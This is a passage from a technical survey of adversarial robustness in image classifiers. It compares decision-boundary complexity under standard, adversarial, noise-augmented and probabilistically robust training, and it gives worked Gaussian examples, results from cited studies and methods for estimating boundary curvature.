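In Nakkiran's other example, the label depends on n bits in a way that takes exponential time to compute, but one extra entry of the input also encodes the label as a very small difference in value. An ordinary classifier can read that entry, but an attacker can erase the difference, so a robust classifier has to compute the label from the n bits. "Complexity" here means running time, and Nakkiran concedes that such data are unlikely to occur in nature.

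The number of parameters needed for robustness also depends on the perturbation radius. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) studies this number for ReLU networks that must robustly fit any N training points. It expresses the radius as a ratio ρ to half the smallest distance between points of different classes. When ρ is at most 1/(5N√d), where d is the input dimension, robust fitting needs no more parameters than ordinary fitting, apart from logarithmic factors. For a training set the size of CIFAR-10, that limit is about one in 14 million, which is too small to matter in practice.

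At larger budgets, some datasets require a first hidden layer with at least ρ² min(N − 1, d) units. On CIFAR-10, half the smallest distance between images of different classes is 1.375, so the common Euclidean budget of 0.5 gives ρ = 0.36. The bound is then about 406 units, or 1.2 million weights in the first layer, which is modest for an image network. Kim and colleagues prove that around 8 billion weights, ignoring constants and logarithms, are enough for every dataset. The number needed for the worst dataset could be anywhere in between, and real photographs may need fewer weights than the worst case.

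### Are the boundaries of ordinary networks too simple?

These theorems about what robustness can require don't show what boundaries training produces. In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues trained three ReLU networks of different widths and depths to separate coloured blobs in the plane, and compared their boundaries with the nearest-neighbour rule's. The networks' boundaries were much simpler and passed closer to the blobs. The researchers conclude that standard training favours boundaries simpler than robustness requires.

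They also trained networks on blobs centred on points with whole-number coordinates, with one class at (a, a) and the other at (a, a + 1). A straight line can separate the classes, but its distance from the nearest centres is at most 0.35. A staircase between the blobs can stay at least 0.5 from every centre. The adversarially trained network had the widest margin, and its regions looked the most complex.

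A rule that rounds both coordinates and checks whether their sum is even also produces the staircase. Sanyal and colleagues point out that the family of such rules has a slightly lower VC dimension than straight lines do. The VC dimension, a standard measure of how much data learning requires, is the largest number of points that a family can label in every possible way. A boundary that looks complicated in the plane can therefore come from a very restricted family.

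In their other experiments, adversarially trained networks failed to fit some of the training data. When the blobs varied in size, these networks ignored the smallest ones and kept a wide margin around the rest, while standard networks classified every blob but left very thin margins around many of them. Similarly, when Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training images, a standard network fitted all of them. An adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels.

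A network usually needs a separate small region to fit a mislabelled image, so leaving the image unfitted removes some boundary. About 9,000 images received random labels, of which some 8,100 must have been wrong, so the adversarially trained network still fitted most of the wrong labels and the effect was limited. Adversarial training can thus add bends to the boundary between large groups of images and remove small regions around unusual ones. Which effect is greater depends on the data.

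### Evidence that robust training simplifies

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, trained decision trees, which classify an input by comparing one entry at a time with a threshold. Ordinary training picks the threshold that best separates the classes. They instead assumed that an attacker can move any example within ε of the threshold to either side, and picked the threshold with the best worst-case result. This favours thresholds with few examples nearby.

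Robust single trees were more accurate than ordinary ones on two of three small datasets, and Chen and colleagues suggest "implicit regularization" as one possible reason. The evidence is thin. The larger gain, from 92.9% to 98.6%, amounts to four test examples out of 70, and on the third dataset accuracy fell from 74.7% to 68.8%. When they combined many trees, three of the eleven robust models used deeper trees than the ordinary models because some datasets needed the extra depth for comparable accuracy. Deeper trees allow a boundary with more pieces, but Chen and colleagues did not count the pieces, so these results could support either answer.

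Piwek, Klukowski and Hu (2023), in *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers*, did count them. Any ReLU network's score can be written as the difference of two functions, each the maximum of a list of linear functions. The boundary lies where the two maxima are equal, and a convex-hull calculation finds every flat piece of it. They applied this to small networks with two hidden layers on two artificial datasets in the plane, training ten networks for each entry in the table:

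| Training | Pieces, nine clusters | Pieces, spiral | Test accuracy, spiral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43 | 377 | 93.6% |
| With Gaussian noise | 41 | 272 | 99.2% |
| Adversarial | 36 | 259 | 99.4% |

On the spiral, both kinds of robust training removed more than a quarter of the pieces, far more than the variation between runs. On the clusters, the difference between standard training and training with noise is too small to mean much. These counts are for the trained networks themselves, without voting over noisy copies of the input.

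Judging by their accuracy on the spiral, standard networks sometimes missed its shape altogether, so some of the extra pieces in their boundaries probably came from a bad fit. This may be why robust training produced a simpler boundary there. In the zigzag example, the accurate boundary has only one piece, so robust training cannot remove any. Whether robust training adds or removes pieces therefore depends partly on what standard training would have produced.

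### Neighbour sets and the threshold R*

Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022), in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, tried to answer the question for real images without having to know the boundary. Their method works on one image x and one other class at a time:

1. Find the d images of the other class that are nearest to x, where d is the number of dimensions.
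2. Form the convex hull of these neighbours, which is the set of all their weighted averages.
3. Find the point of the hull closest to x, called the projection of x, and measure its distance r′ from x.
4. Compare r′ with half the distance from x to its nearest neighbour in the other class.

A flat surface can separate x from its neighbours as long as x lies outside their convex hull. But if the perturbation budget reaches x's projection onto the hull, and the projection must keep x's class, no flat surface can separate them, because any half-space that contains all the neighbours also contains all their averages, including the projection. The boundary must bend near x. R* is the smallest r′ in the dataset.

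On CIFAR-10, R* is 0.578, well below 1.375, which is half the distance between the nearest images of different classes. Of the 450,000 combinations of an image and another class, 132 have a projection closer than 1.375. Kienitz and colleagues call these projections globally critical. They found 2,501 in SVHN and none in MNIST or Fashion-MNIST.

R* is too high a threshold if every training image has the same budget. In the zigzag example, the point (4, −1) has neighbours (0, 1) and (8, 1), and its projection is (4, 1), so r′ is 2. A single straight line already fails at any budget above 1, because it must also keep that distance from the neighbours. The best flat surface lies halfway between x and the hull, so the threshold is r′/2. For CIFAR-10 that is 0.289, below the common Euclidean budget of 0.5. Even on MNIST, the boundary would need extra bending at budgets above 0.83.

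With the same correction, a flat surface fails at a budget of 0.5 when r′ is below 1, which is true of at most 132 of the 450,000 combinations. Even where the boundary has to bend, it may not become more complicated overall, since it may already bend there for other reasons. Kienitz and colleagues assume that local complexity carries over to the whole boundary, because networks seem to build connected regions.

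They then compared thirteen published robust networks with networks of the same architectures that they retrained without a defence. In the four pairs shown in the main text, the robust networks assigned 79% to 94% of the critical projections to the same class as the original image, compared with 50% to 62% for the retrained networks. They conclude from this that robust networks learn more complex boundaries.

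The test does not establish that conclusion, because it checked the predicted class at 132 points and did not count boundary pieces. All of these points lie within 1.375 of their original images. A network with wider margins will usually predict the same class over such distances, whatever the shape of its boundary elsewhere. The argument also holds only if the network classifies the neighbours correctly. If it gets some of them wrong, a flat boundary may still be enough, and adversarially trained networks often make such errors. In the experiments by Sanyal and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained with a Euclidean budget of 1 labelled only 86% of its training images correctly.

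The projections are also a problem because each is an average of other images. Kienitz and colleagues report that most are strongly blurred and show no recognisable object, so it is unclear why a good classifier should give them the original image's class. The researchers added to the CIFAR-10 training set the 26,608 projections that were closer than half the distance to the nearest neighbour. Test accuracy fell when these projections had the original image's class and rose when they had the neighbours' class. The researchers accept that training with budgets above R* can amount to training on wrong labels. In such cases, the extra bend is an error caused by robust training, and a robust boundary does not need it.

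### Which claims still conflict?

The low curvature measured near images is compatible with every argument for a more complicated boundary, since none of them requires sharp bends close to the data. It is also compatible with the theorems about network size. The open disagreement is over the number of pieces in large image networks. Kienitz and colleagues infer an increase, while the counts by Piwek and colleagues would suggest a decrease if they applied to these networks.

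Counting all the pieces of a large network is impractical. Piwek and colleagues say that their method scales badly with input dimension and depth. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves the related result that, with just two hidden layers, it is NP-hard even to approximate the number of regions on which the whole network is linear.

The number of linear regions near the images would not settle the question anyway. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024) estimates how many of a network's creases pass close to each image during very long standard training. Late in training, the creases moved away from the images and gathered along the decision boundary, while accuracy under attack rose. The network became simpler near the data and more complicated at the boundary. The rise in robustness is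 less certain, because the attack relied on gradients, and long training can inflate the scores and make the gradients uninformative. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2024) proves that a low density of creases around the data limits how much the scores vary there, but this result does not address the number of boundary pieces.

One practical test is to count the boundary pieces in the same two-dimensional slices for a standard and an adversarially trained network. Humayun and colleagues can compute every crease and the exact boundary within such a slice. Slices can misrepresent the shape of the full boundary, but counts from many slices, chosen the same way for both networks, would at least allow a comparison.

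Studies also disagree about whether training on more classes makes a network more robust. Sanyal and colleagues trained a network on the 100 detailed classes of CIFAR-100 and then merged its predictions into broader classes. It made fewer errors under attack than a network trained directly on the broad classes. Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020) found the opposite on CIFAR-10 in *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*. Networks trained with two or four labels were more robust at telling one class from all the others than networks trained with ten. The training method may explain the difference, since Qian and colleagues used adversarial training and Sanyal and colleagues did not. Detailed labels might help a standard network by making it learn boundaries it would otherwise leave out, but hurt an adversarially trained one by requiring it to be robust at boundaries the final task does not need.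 Running both kinds of training on the same sets of labels would test this.

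## How do smoothed and adversarially trained boundaries differ?

Randomized smoothing averages over random changes to an input, while adversarial training uses only the worst change. The best boundary can therefore differ between the two methods, even for very simple data.

### Two classes on a line

Suppose the inputs are numbers. Class A makes up 80% of them and follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Class B makes up the other 20% and follows a Gaussian with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The classifier predicts A below a threshold t and B above it.

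1. The best ordinary threshold is where both classes are equally common, so 0.8 exp(−t²/2) = 0.2 exp(−(t − 2)²/2). Taking logarithms gives log 4 = 2t − 2, or t = 1.69. This is to the right of the midpoint because A is more common.
2. Smoothing at prediction time leaves the threshold at 1.69, as it does any flat boundary. It does add a certificate, with a radius of 1.69 for an input at 0.
3. Noise-augmented training with σ = 0.5 raises the variance of each class to 1.25. The condition becomes log 4 = (2t − 2)/1.25, which gives t = 1.87.
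4. In adversarial training with ε = 0.5, the worst attack moves every A input right by 0.5 and every B input left by 0.5. The means become 0.5 and 1.5, the condition becomes log 4 = t − 1, and t = 2.39.

The last threshold is beyond the mean of class B, so the classifier misclassifies 65% of B inputs even without an attack. No other region does better against this attacker, because the attacker can make the same two shifts against any classifier, and no classifier has a lower error rate on the shifted classes than this one. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) gives this argument.

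The total error rates are:

| Threshold | Unaltered inputs | Noise, σ = 0.5 | Attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.69 (ordinary, with or without voting) | 11.2% | 13.0% | 20.8% |
| 1.87 (noise-augmented) | 11.4% | 12.9% | 19.7% |
| 2.39 (adversarial) | 13.7% | 14.0% | 18.6% |

Each threshold is best under the conditions it was designed for. Under attack, the ordinary threshold is wrong slightly more often than always answering A, which is wrong 20% of the time.

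If the classes were equally common, log 4 would become log 1 = 0, and all the thresholds would be at 1. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) proves that for two balanced Gaussian classes of this kind, the classifier with the highest ordinary accuracy is also the most robust. If one class is more common than the other, the most accurate classifier is not the most robust.

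### How much noise matches an attack?

For general σ and ε, the two kinds of training give these thresholds:

- noise-augmented: 1 + (1 + σ²)(log 4)/2
- adversarial: 1 + (log 4)/(2 − 2ε)

When σ and ε are both 0.01, noise moves the threshold by 0.00007 and the attack moves it by 0.007. Noise moves it less because random changes towards and away from the threshold cancel to first order, leaving only the small widening of the classes. An attacker's changes don't cancel because they always push towards the threshold.

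The thresholds agree when σ² = ε/(1 − ε). For example, noise with σ = 1 gives the same threshold, 2.39, as an attack with ε = 0.5. No finite σ matches an attack with ε = 1, because the attacker can then make the two classes coincide, and the threshold goes to infinity as ε approaches 1.

A similar match holds in many dimensions if the classes have means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how the inputs vary around each mean. The formula for the best classifier under attack in *The Interplay* has the normal w = Σ⁻¹(μ − εz), where z is the direction of the worst attack. For a Euclidean attack z is w/‖w‖, and solving for w gives

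w = (Σ + cI)⁻¹ μ, with c = ε/‖w‖

Noise-augmented training gives the same expression with c = σ².

For example, suppose the first feature has class means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has means of ±0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The features are equally informative, but an attacker can erase the second with a much smaller change. Ordinary training gives a boundary with the normal (1, 5), which relies mainly on the second feature. Training with noise at σ = 0.5, or against attacks of length 0.26, gives the normal (0.80, 0.69). This reduces the angle between the normal and the line through the class means from 67° to 29°. Voting over noisy inputs without retraining would not turn the boundary, because it is flat.

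*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proves a related result for a classifier that learns the means and covariance of two Gaussian classes. Adversarial training mixes the learned covariance with the identity matrix, which can turn the boundary's normal towards the line between the means.

They also showed that real photographs contain small but informative features like the second one in the example. They altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen class. They then labelled the image with that class. The labels looked wrong to people, but a new network trained on these images still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly. It must have learned from patterns too small for people to notice.

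### A class between two others

The match between noise and attacks fails with three classes. Dobriban and colleagues consider three Gaussian classes in a row, with shares of 35%, 30% and 35%, and show that the most robust classifier may never predict the middle one. A small change in the attack budget can abruptly change the form of the best classifier.

When the three classes have means of −2, 0 and 2 and standard deviations of 1, the ordinary classifier assigns the interval from −0.92 to 0.92 to the middle class. As ε grows, the best interval under attack slowly narrows to between about −0.88 and 0.88. Once ε reaches about 0.35, dropping the middle class and using a single threshold at 0 works better.

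Noise has much less effect here. Training with σ = 0.35 gives the middle class an interval of ±0.91, and a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, at the same noise level, barely changes it. Noise-augmented training would not remove the middle class until σ reached about 3.5. The attacker can move inputs near either end of the interval by the full perturbation budget, while random noise rarely moves them that far.

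### Tolerating a few bad perturbations

Probabilistic robustness is a compromise between average-case and worst-case robustness. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) counts an input as an error only if the classifier is wrong on more than a fraction ρ of the random perturbations within the budget.

On the line, with changes spread evenly between −ε and ε, this is equivalent to an attack of length ε(1 − 2ρ). For ε = 0.5 the thresholds are:

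| Tolerated share ρ | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.39 |
| 0.01 | 2.36 |
| 0.1 | 2.16 |
| 0.25 | 1.92 |
| 0.5 | 1.69 |

For two classes, the objective at ρ = 0.5 counts the errors of a majority vote over the changed inputs, so varying ρ moves between adversarial training and training for a vote. SmoothAdv instead combines the two by training the vote to withstand the worst change to the input.

In many dimensions, the compromise is much closer to ordinary training, because a random change has a small component in any one direction. For a Euclidean ball in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, ρ = 0.01 is equivalent to an attack of size about 0.04ε. If the two Gaussian classes differ along a single direction in that space, the threshold for ε = 0.5 is about 1.71 instead of 2.36.

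Robey and colleagues prove that, for any fixed ρ above zero, requiring this kind of robustness raises the error above the best ordinary error rate by an amount that shrinks like 1/√d. They present this as an advantage over adversarial training, whose extra error does not vanish. But the extra error vanishes because the boundary hardly moves, so the classifier gains little protection from an attacker who can find the rare changes that cause mistakes.

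Their CIFAR-10 results show both effects. The budget was 8 brightness levels per entry, and the last column gives the share of images that kept the correct class under at least 99% of random changes:

| Training | Unaltered images | Gradient attack | 99% of random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.4% | 1.3% | 79.2% |
| Noise-augmented | 94.2% | 1.1% | 79.2% |
| Probabilistic | 93.8% | 0.7% | 88.6% |
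| Adversarial | 84.4% | 47.1% | 82.3% |

Probabilistic training gives the best protection against random changes but almost none against attacks. The result for noise-augmented training is weak evidence about networks trained for smoothing, because the noise had a standard deviation of less than 5 levels on the 0–255 pixel scale, compared with 64 for smoothing at σ = 0.25.

### The boundary of a probabilistically robust classifier

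*It begins with a boundary* (Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues, 2023) shows that, under this definition, a misclassified image carries no penalty if nearly all the changed versions of it are classified correctly. The best region can therefore include a thin spike of the wrong class that ends at a training image. A majority vote would remove the spike, but a network used without voting would misclassify the image.

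The modified objective also counts an error whenever the unaltered image is misclassified. The risk then splits into the ordinary risk plus a perimeter, as in adversarial training. This perimeter counts the correctly classified inputs that cross the boundary under more than a share ρ of the random changes.

For a fixed region with a smooth boundary, they prove that this perimeter divided by ε approaches a weighted boundary area as ε shrinks. When the random changes are uniform in a ball, this limit is the density-weighted area from adversarial training multiplied by a constant. The constant is 1 at ρ = 0 and zero from ρ = 0.5 upwards. For ρ = 0.01 in 3,072 dimensions it is about 0.04, the same factor as for the equivalent attack. The objective therefore favours short boundaries in the same way as adversarial training, but much more weakly. The proof doesn't show that the best regions approach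 one with the smallest weighted area as the budget shrinks.

It is not known whether a best region always exists when the cut-off at ρ is sharp. Where the budgets around two training points overlap, a sequence of equally good regions can alternate between the classes in ever finer strips without converging to any region. Bungert and colleagues prove that a best region exists under a softer rule, in which the penalty rises in proportion to the share of bad changes and reaches its maximum at ρ. Under mild conditions, the lowest possible risk under this rule approaches that of adversarial training as ρ goes to zero. For the best regions to approach those of adversarial training too, the random changes must also be able to land on other data points within the budget.

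Bungert and colleagues then looked for misclassified CIFAR-10 images whose neighbours were mostly classified correctly. Such images were rare, and the modified objective did not clearly reduce their number. They attribute this to the small random samples that training uses to estimate the share of bad changes.

### Islands of the wrong class

*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) describes these spikes as tiny islands where the classifier's prediction changes. Smoothing removes the islands by averaging, without having to find them, but noise strong enough to do this also causes many errors when the correct boundary is not flat. Adversarial training can preserve a curved boundary, but it corrects only the islands that its attacks find.

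The measure of success is the boundary volume, the probability that an input lies within a distance r of the boundary. The algorithm replaces the attack with a condition that a program can check. It fits a polynomial Q(x, a) to the labels, where a is an extra coordinate representing distance, and requires Q to rise at least as fast with a as it does in any direction of x. If δ is no longer than r, moving from x + δ back to x while raising a from 0 to r then cannot lower Q. So Q(x, r) is an upper bound on Q(x + δ, 0) for every such δ, and Q(x, −r) is similarly a lower bound. The algorithm enforces the condition only approximately, then smooths the polynomial with Gaussian noise and thresholds it at a random level.

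For Gaussian inputs, Lange and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier has a small boundary volume and is nearly as accurate as the best classifier whose boundary volume is at most Kr for every r. Accuracy and a provably small boundary volume are therefore compatible in that setting. However, the algorithm is far too slow for images. For small r, its running time grows like the number of dimensions raised to a power of about K²/η², where η is the allowed extra error. With K = 1 and η = 0.1, the power is about 100, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants.

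### Gradients that look meaningful

If a program repeatedly changes an image to raise an adversarially trained network's score for a chosen class, the image starts to look like that class. With a standard network, the same procedure mostly adds grainy noise. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) found in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* that smoothed networks also produce recognisable changes.

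One experiment changed images to raise a target class's score on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with noise at σ = 0.5. Each step used the gradient of that score averaged over 20 noisy copies of the image, and the total change was limited to a Euclidean distance of 40. The resulting images resembled the target class, as did those from an adversarially trained network. With σ = 1 the images tended to show one coherent object, while with σ = 0.25 they showed parts of the object scattered across the image. The evidence for the resemblance is a set of example images, with no numerical measure.

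The Gaussian example suggests a reason. In that example, noise and attacks both turn the normal away from small features and towards the difference between the class means, so the normals of both kinds of classifier may point along changes that people can see. The pictures do not establish this, because they come from the gradient of one class's score. The normal is the gradient of the difference between two scores, so any feature that raises both equally cancels out. A change of 40 is also more than ten times the largest radius that Cohen and colleagues certified in their main results, so most of the path may lie far beyond the nearest boundary.

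The experiment also does not show whether the gradients are meaningful because of the training or the averaging. The gradient of an averaged score is the average of the gradients at the noisy copies, so averaging removes fine detail that differs from copy to copy. Comparing a noise-trained network's gradients with and without averaging, at points on the boundary, would help separate the two effects. Even a meaningful normal does not show how far away the boundary is or how much it curves.

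### Small noise and small budgets

In the limit, repeated votes with small noise and the modified training scheme of Bungert, Laux and Stinson both move the boundary by a mean curvature flow. The flow for votes does not depend on the density of the data, while the flow for the training scheme is weighted by that density and also pushes the boundary towards sparser data.

Smoothing a classifier once moves a curved boundary by a distance proportional to σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, while one step of adversarial training moves it by a distance proportional to ε, the maximum size of the perturbation.

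The methods can move the same boundary by very different distances. Suppose inputs have uniform density in the plane, class 1 has probability 0.9 inside a disc of radius 10 and 0.1 outside it, and σ and ε are both 0.5. One vote moves the boundary inwards by about 0.0125, and one step of the modified scheme moves it by about 0.05. Ordinary adversarial training, which keeps the true labels, moves the best boundary inwards by the full 0.5. The boundary stops there, while repeated votes or further steps of the modified scheme would eventually remove the disc.

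Smoothing changes the boundary wherever it is curved, even far from any image, whereas moving the boundary can lower the adversarial training loss only where it lies within the attack radius of the training data.

### Measuring both boundaries in the same way

Some experiments directly compare how training with noise and adversarial training affect the boundary. On the spiral, Piwek and colleagues counted similar numbers of boundary pieces after each. Ford and colleagues included both kinds of network when they used error rates in noise to predict the distance to the nearest error. Both studies measured networks without smoothing's vote over noisy copies of the input, so they show the effect of training with noise but not of smoothing itself.

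Near the boundary, a smoothed classifier run with a finite number of votes can give different answers for the same input, as Maho and colleagues point out. This makes it harder to extend the curvature measurements of Paiton and colleagues to smoothed classifiers. With 1,000 votes at σ = 0.25, the sampling error is equivalent to a distance of about 0.01 from a flat boundary, so locating the boundary much more precisely than that requires more votes.

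In another respect smoothed classifiers are easier to measure. Their vote shares have second derivatives everywhere, even if the base classifier is a ReLU network. With two classes, let p be the vote share of the image's class, and let v be a unit vector along the boundary. Differentiating the Gaussian average gives the curvature in direction v:

κ = E[ 1{the copy gets the image's class} × (1 − (v·η)²/σ²) ] / (σ²‖∇p‖)

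The gradient has a similar formula, ∇p = E[ 1{the copy gets the image's class} × η ]/σ². A program therefore needs only the votes and the noise vectors to estimate both. With 100,000 votes at σ = 0.25, the standard error of κ on a nearly flat boundary is about 0.03 per direction.

Votes collected at more than one noise level can also reveal the shape of the base classifier's boundary. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) shows that the usual certificate cannot detect the boundary's local curvature, and that probing with several noise distributions can in theory bring the certificate arbitrarily close to the best possible one.

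A simple version of this idea follows from the formula for small noise. If the base boundary is at distance m and its principal curvatures add up to H, then the radius computed from the exact vote share is approximately

σ Φ⁻¹(p) = m − σ²H/2

Two noise levels are enough to solve for m and H. For example, vote shares of 98.9% at σ = 0.2 and 91.4% at σ = 0.3 give radii of 0.46 and 0.41, so m is about 0.5 and H about 2. These uncertified estimates are reliable only if the noise mostly meets one smooth piece of boundary. For CIFAR-10 images, noise at σ = 0.2 has a length of about 11, much larger than these radii, so a third noise level would be needed to check whether the radii fall in proportion to σ². If they do, the same test could directly compare noise-trained and adversarially trained networks.
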